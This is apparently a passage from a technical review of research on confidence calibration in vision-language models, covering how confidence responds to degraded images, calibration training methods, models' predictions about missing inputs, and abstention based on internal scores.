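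The small full-precision model got 22% of the darkest photographs right in one of the two papers and 60% in the other, although both used the same dataset, sample size and darkness settings. The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so the cause is probably a difference in the prompts, the scoring or some detail of the image processing.

Token confidence doesn't always fall when the evidence is harder to see, either. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise to the part of a picture that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but average token confidence barely changed. Their result may differ from Ferdous's because they averaged over the whole response, including reasoning whose wording may be easy to predict whatever the picture shows. Ferdous averaged over the short answer alone.

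### Agreement between repeated answers

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, tested 40 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on medical images with 18 kinds of damage. Radiologists chose the strengths so that a diagnosis remained possible. To measure confidence, the researchers asked each question ten times and calculated

*confidence = 1 − H ÷ log K*,

where *H* is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, and *K* is the number of options. Confidence is 1 if all ten answers agree. Liu and colleagues report that models became more overconfident as the images got worse.

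The size of that overconfidence is hard to interpret, because this measure isn't a probability of being right. If seven of ten answers are the same and the other three options get one answer each, the confidence is only 0.32. The growing gap does show that accuracy fell faster than agreement, but agreement can also come from a language prior. A model that answers "no lesion" for every murky scan would get a perfect confidence score. Accuracy also fell only three points on average across six types of task, to 36.6% on damaged images.

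### Confident answers that ignore the relevant detail

A model's confidence, like its accuracy, may survive blurring because enough detail remains or because the model never used the detail. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the region containing the object each question was about and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Across six open models, the probabilities barely changed for 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for one of the models, that share was only 6%, so the model did respond to pictures in general.

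In six examples, three models gave wrong answers with more than 99% token confidence, and blurring the object made almost no difference. A threshold on token confidence would accept all of these answers. Stated confidence wouldn't help much either, because on questions about whether an object was present, its correlation with sensitivity to the blur was between −0.08 and 0.05 in all six models.

Zhang also trained probes on the models' vision encoders, using pictures chosen because blurring them had barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's output. The probes distinguished blurred from clean versions with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and treats the difference as a measure of the disconnect between encoder and language model. This exaggerates the disconnect, because a probe would get 50% by guessing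 and the pictures were chosen for how little one model's output changed. The probes do show that blurring usually made a detectable difference to the encoders' representations.

Sensitivity to blur predicted errors well for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with an AUROC of 0.85 on mathematics questions and 0.87 on science questions, though the sets had only 34 and 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.29, so answers that were more sensitive to blur were more often wrong. On three tests of perception, token confidence was the best predictor in 10 of 18 combinations of model and test.

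### Training confidence to fall

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on clean and damaged versions of the same picture. Training penalised a model unless its stated confidence fell far enough on the damaged version:

*penalty = max(0, c(damaged) − c(clean) + m + αs)*.

Here *c* is confidence, *s* is the severity of the damage, and *m* and *α* set the required drop. If the required drop is 10 points and the model's stated confidence is 80% for the clean picture, a stated confidence above 70% for the damaged one reduces its reward. The method reduced calibration error with little effect on accuracy.

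The penalty applies even when the damaged picture still shows the answer. The researchers also tested the models on the same eight kinds of damage used in training, so a model could do well by recognising the look of noise or compression and lowering its stated confidence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, instead add noise to the object the question asks about, and Du and colleagues also target important regions. Targeted noise links the training more closely to the evidence needed to answer the question.

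*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains a model to state one confidence score for what it saw (*v*) and another for its reasoning (*r*). The combined score, 2*vr* ÷ (*v* + *r*), stays close to the lower of the two. If the model is 20% sure of what it saw and 90% sure of its reasoning, its combined confidence is 33%, while an ordinary average would be 55%. Since nobody had labelled which visual descriptions were correct, training rewarded a higher *v* when the description's word probabilities clearly favoured particular words and would change greatly if most of the picture were hidden.

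Across 13 benchmarks, this reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's average ECE from 0.421 to 0.098. Its accuracy also rose from 52% to 73%, which would lower an overconfident model's ECE even if its stated confidence didn't change. The rise in AUROC from 0.52 to 0.76 is better evidence that its confidence became more informative.

### Calibration as evidence of monitoring

A model can be well calibrated without checking its input. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, point out that it could learn how often it gets questions of each difficulty right and state that rate every time. They tested a model trained with Xiao and colleagues' method by replacing only its written description of a picture with a different one. Its confidence barely changed in 82% to 90% of comparisons, compared with about 40% for the model without that training, though they tested that model somewhat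 differently.

Yang and colleagues also hid parts of the text that the models wrote before stating their confidence. Confidence fell a little as they hid more of the text, then rose when they hid all of it. Confidence also didn't fall consistently after a model wrote something like "wait, let me recheck".

These results are good evidence that the models' confidence depends little on their written reasoning. They are weaker evidence that confidence doesn't depend on the picture, because the models still had the picture when the researchers replaced the description. A model could disregard a wrong description and judge its answer from the picture.

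When a model's confidence falls on blurred pictures, the blur is affecting what the model reports, which is a form of monitoring. But the model may be monitoring only image quality. If it monitors whether it has enough evidence, blurring a photograph of an arm should lower its confidence about a mole's border more than about the mole's position.

Constant confidence is ambiguous too, because "90%" may be a stock reply that leaves out what the model does track.

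### Predicting the effect of missing evidence

Javadov and colleagues asked models whether partial input was sufficient, and also asked them to predict what they would answer with the missing input restored. The researchers then restored it and compared each answer with the prediction.

The ten models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, four Qwen3.5 models and four Gemma 4 models. Ten models, four tasks and two inputs to withhold in each task made 80 settings. The table gives the median share of answers that models predicted would change and the share that did change.

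| Task | The two inputs | Predicted to change | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a film's genres | Plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Classify a function's symmetry | Formula and graph | 0% | 7.4% |
| Find the maximum flow through a network | Table of numbers and drawing | 0% | 34.4% |
| Answer a question about a driving scene | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

More answers changed than the models had predicted in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, no answers changed at all.

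The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included an instruction to repeat the answer if the missing input would add nothing. The researchers tried four other wordings with Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Removing only that instruction raised the median predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far below the 68.8% of answers that changed. Across the four wordings, actual change exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 settings, equalled it in eight and fell below it in four.

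Letting two small Gemma 4 models reason before answering barely changed the median gap, which went from 42.1 to 40.9 points. It did make them more likely to say that a film poster alone wasn't enough. One model flagged this 56.7% of the time, up from 5.9%, and 94.6% of its flags were right. But restoring the plot changed 92.5% of this model's answers, so flagging posters at random would have been right almost as often. Reasoning seems to have lowered the model's threshold for flagging a problem more than it improved its judgment.

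The gap between predicted and actual change understates the models' self-knowledge. A model might correctly rate the poster as likely to change its answer without being able to predict the new one. If its list of genres has a 40% chance of staying the same and the other 60% is spread over a dozen different lists, its best single prediction is the current list. Even with perfect self-knowledge, it would then predict no change and be wrong 60% of the time.

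The film answers were also unstable. Adding or dropping one genre counted as a change. Among the eight open models, adding the request for a self-report changed a median of 59.8% of the lists based on one input, while restoring the missing input under the plain prompt changed 60.6%. Many of the changes may therefore have had little to do with the new evidence. Treating lists with at least 75% overlap as the same reduced the median gap for the open models only from 60.1 to 56.5 points, but a 50% threshold reduced it to 20.8.

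Asking a model whether the evidence is sufficient doesn't require it to name an unknown answer. Suppose restoring an input changes 70 of 100 answers. Beforehand, the model flagged 14 answers as having insufficient evidence, and 12 of those flags were right. Its precision is 12 ÷ 14 = 86%, compared with 70% for random flags, and its recall is 12 ÷ 70 = 17%. It called the evidence sufficient for the other 86 answers, but 58 of them changed. The model is therefore weak at telling sufficient from insufficient evidence (*d′* of about 0.55) and reluctant to flag insufficient evidence (*c* of about 1.2).

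The models' flags on the film task followed this pattern. Median recall was 0% on the function and network tasks, but the two inputs in those tasks contain the same information, so a model can defensibly call one of them sufficient even if it reads drawings badly.

When models had both the plot and the poster, they also overestimated how often one would have been enough. Their claims implied that neither input alone would have produced the same genres in 14.3% of cases, but the true figure was 38.0%. They were better at locating evidence in the driving scenes. When their claims singled out one set of cameras, that set contained the relevant view 97.3% of the time.

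These experiments don't test whether a model notices a missing input on its own, because the prompts asking for self-reports named what the researchers had withheld.

### Abstaining on the basis of internal scores

Even if a model states its confidence badly, software could use the model's internal signals to decide when the model should answer. Hong and Quan tried this with two scores from their black-frame experiments. One measured how much more likely the black frame made a statement about a blank image, and the other measured how much the frame changed the probabilities of the answer. They ranked each model's answers about the original photographs by one of these scores, chosen according to the failure mode, and kept the top half.

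Average accuracy was 4.7 points higher on the kept answers than on all the answers, whereas keeping a random half lowered it by 0.2 points. Using the second score alone raised accuracy by 4.1 points. The models were right 71.3% of the time across all the answers, so a perfect ranking would have raised accuracy by 28.7 points. The 4.7-point gain was about a sixth of that.

The gain was 9.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 8.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Llama 3.2 11B gained nothing. Pixtral-12B lost 0.7 points, and it was the model that most often registered a black frame and answered anyway. With 500 answers kept per model, chance could easily move a result by two points, so the smallest gains and losses mean little.

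Pooled over all the models, the scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.56. This is unsurprising, because the scores measure how strongly a model responds to losing the picture, not whether it read the picture correctly. A model can rely heavily on a photograph of a mole and still misjudge the mole's border, or ignore the photograph and answer correctly from general knowledge. The photographs in this test were also undamaged, so the gains don't show that the scores would stop a model from answering about a picture it can't make out.
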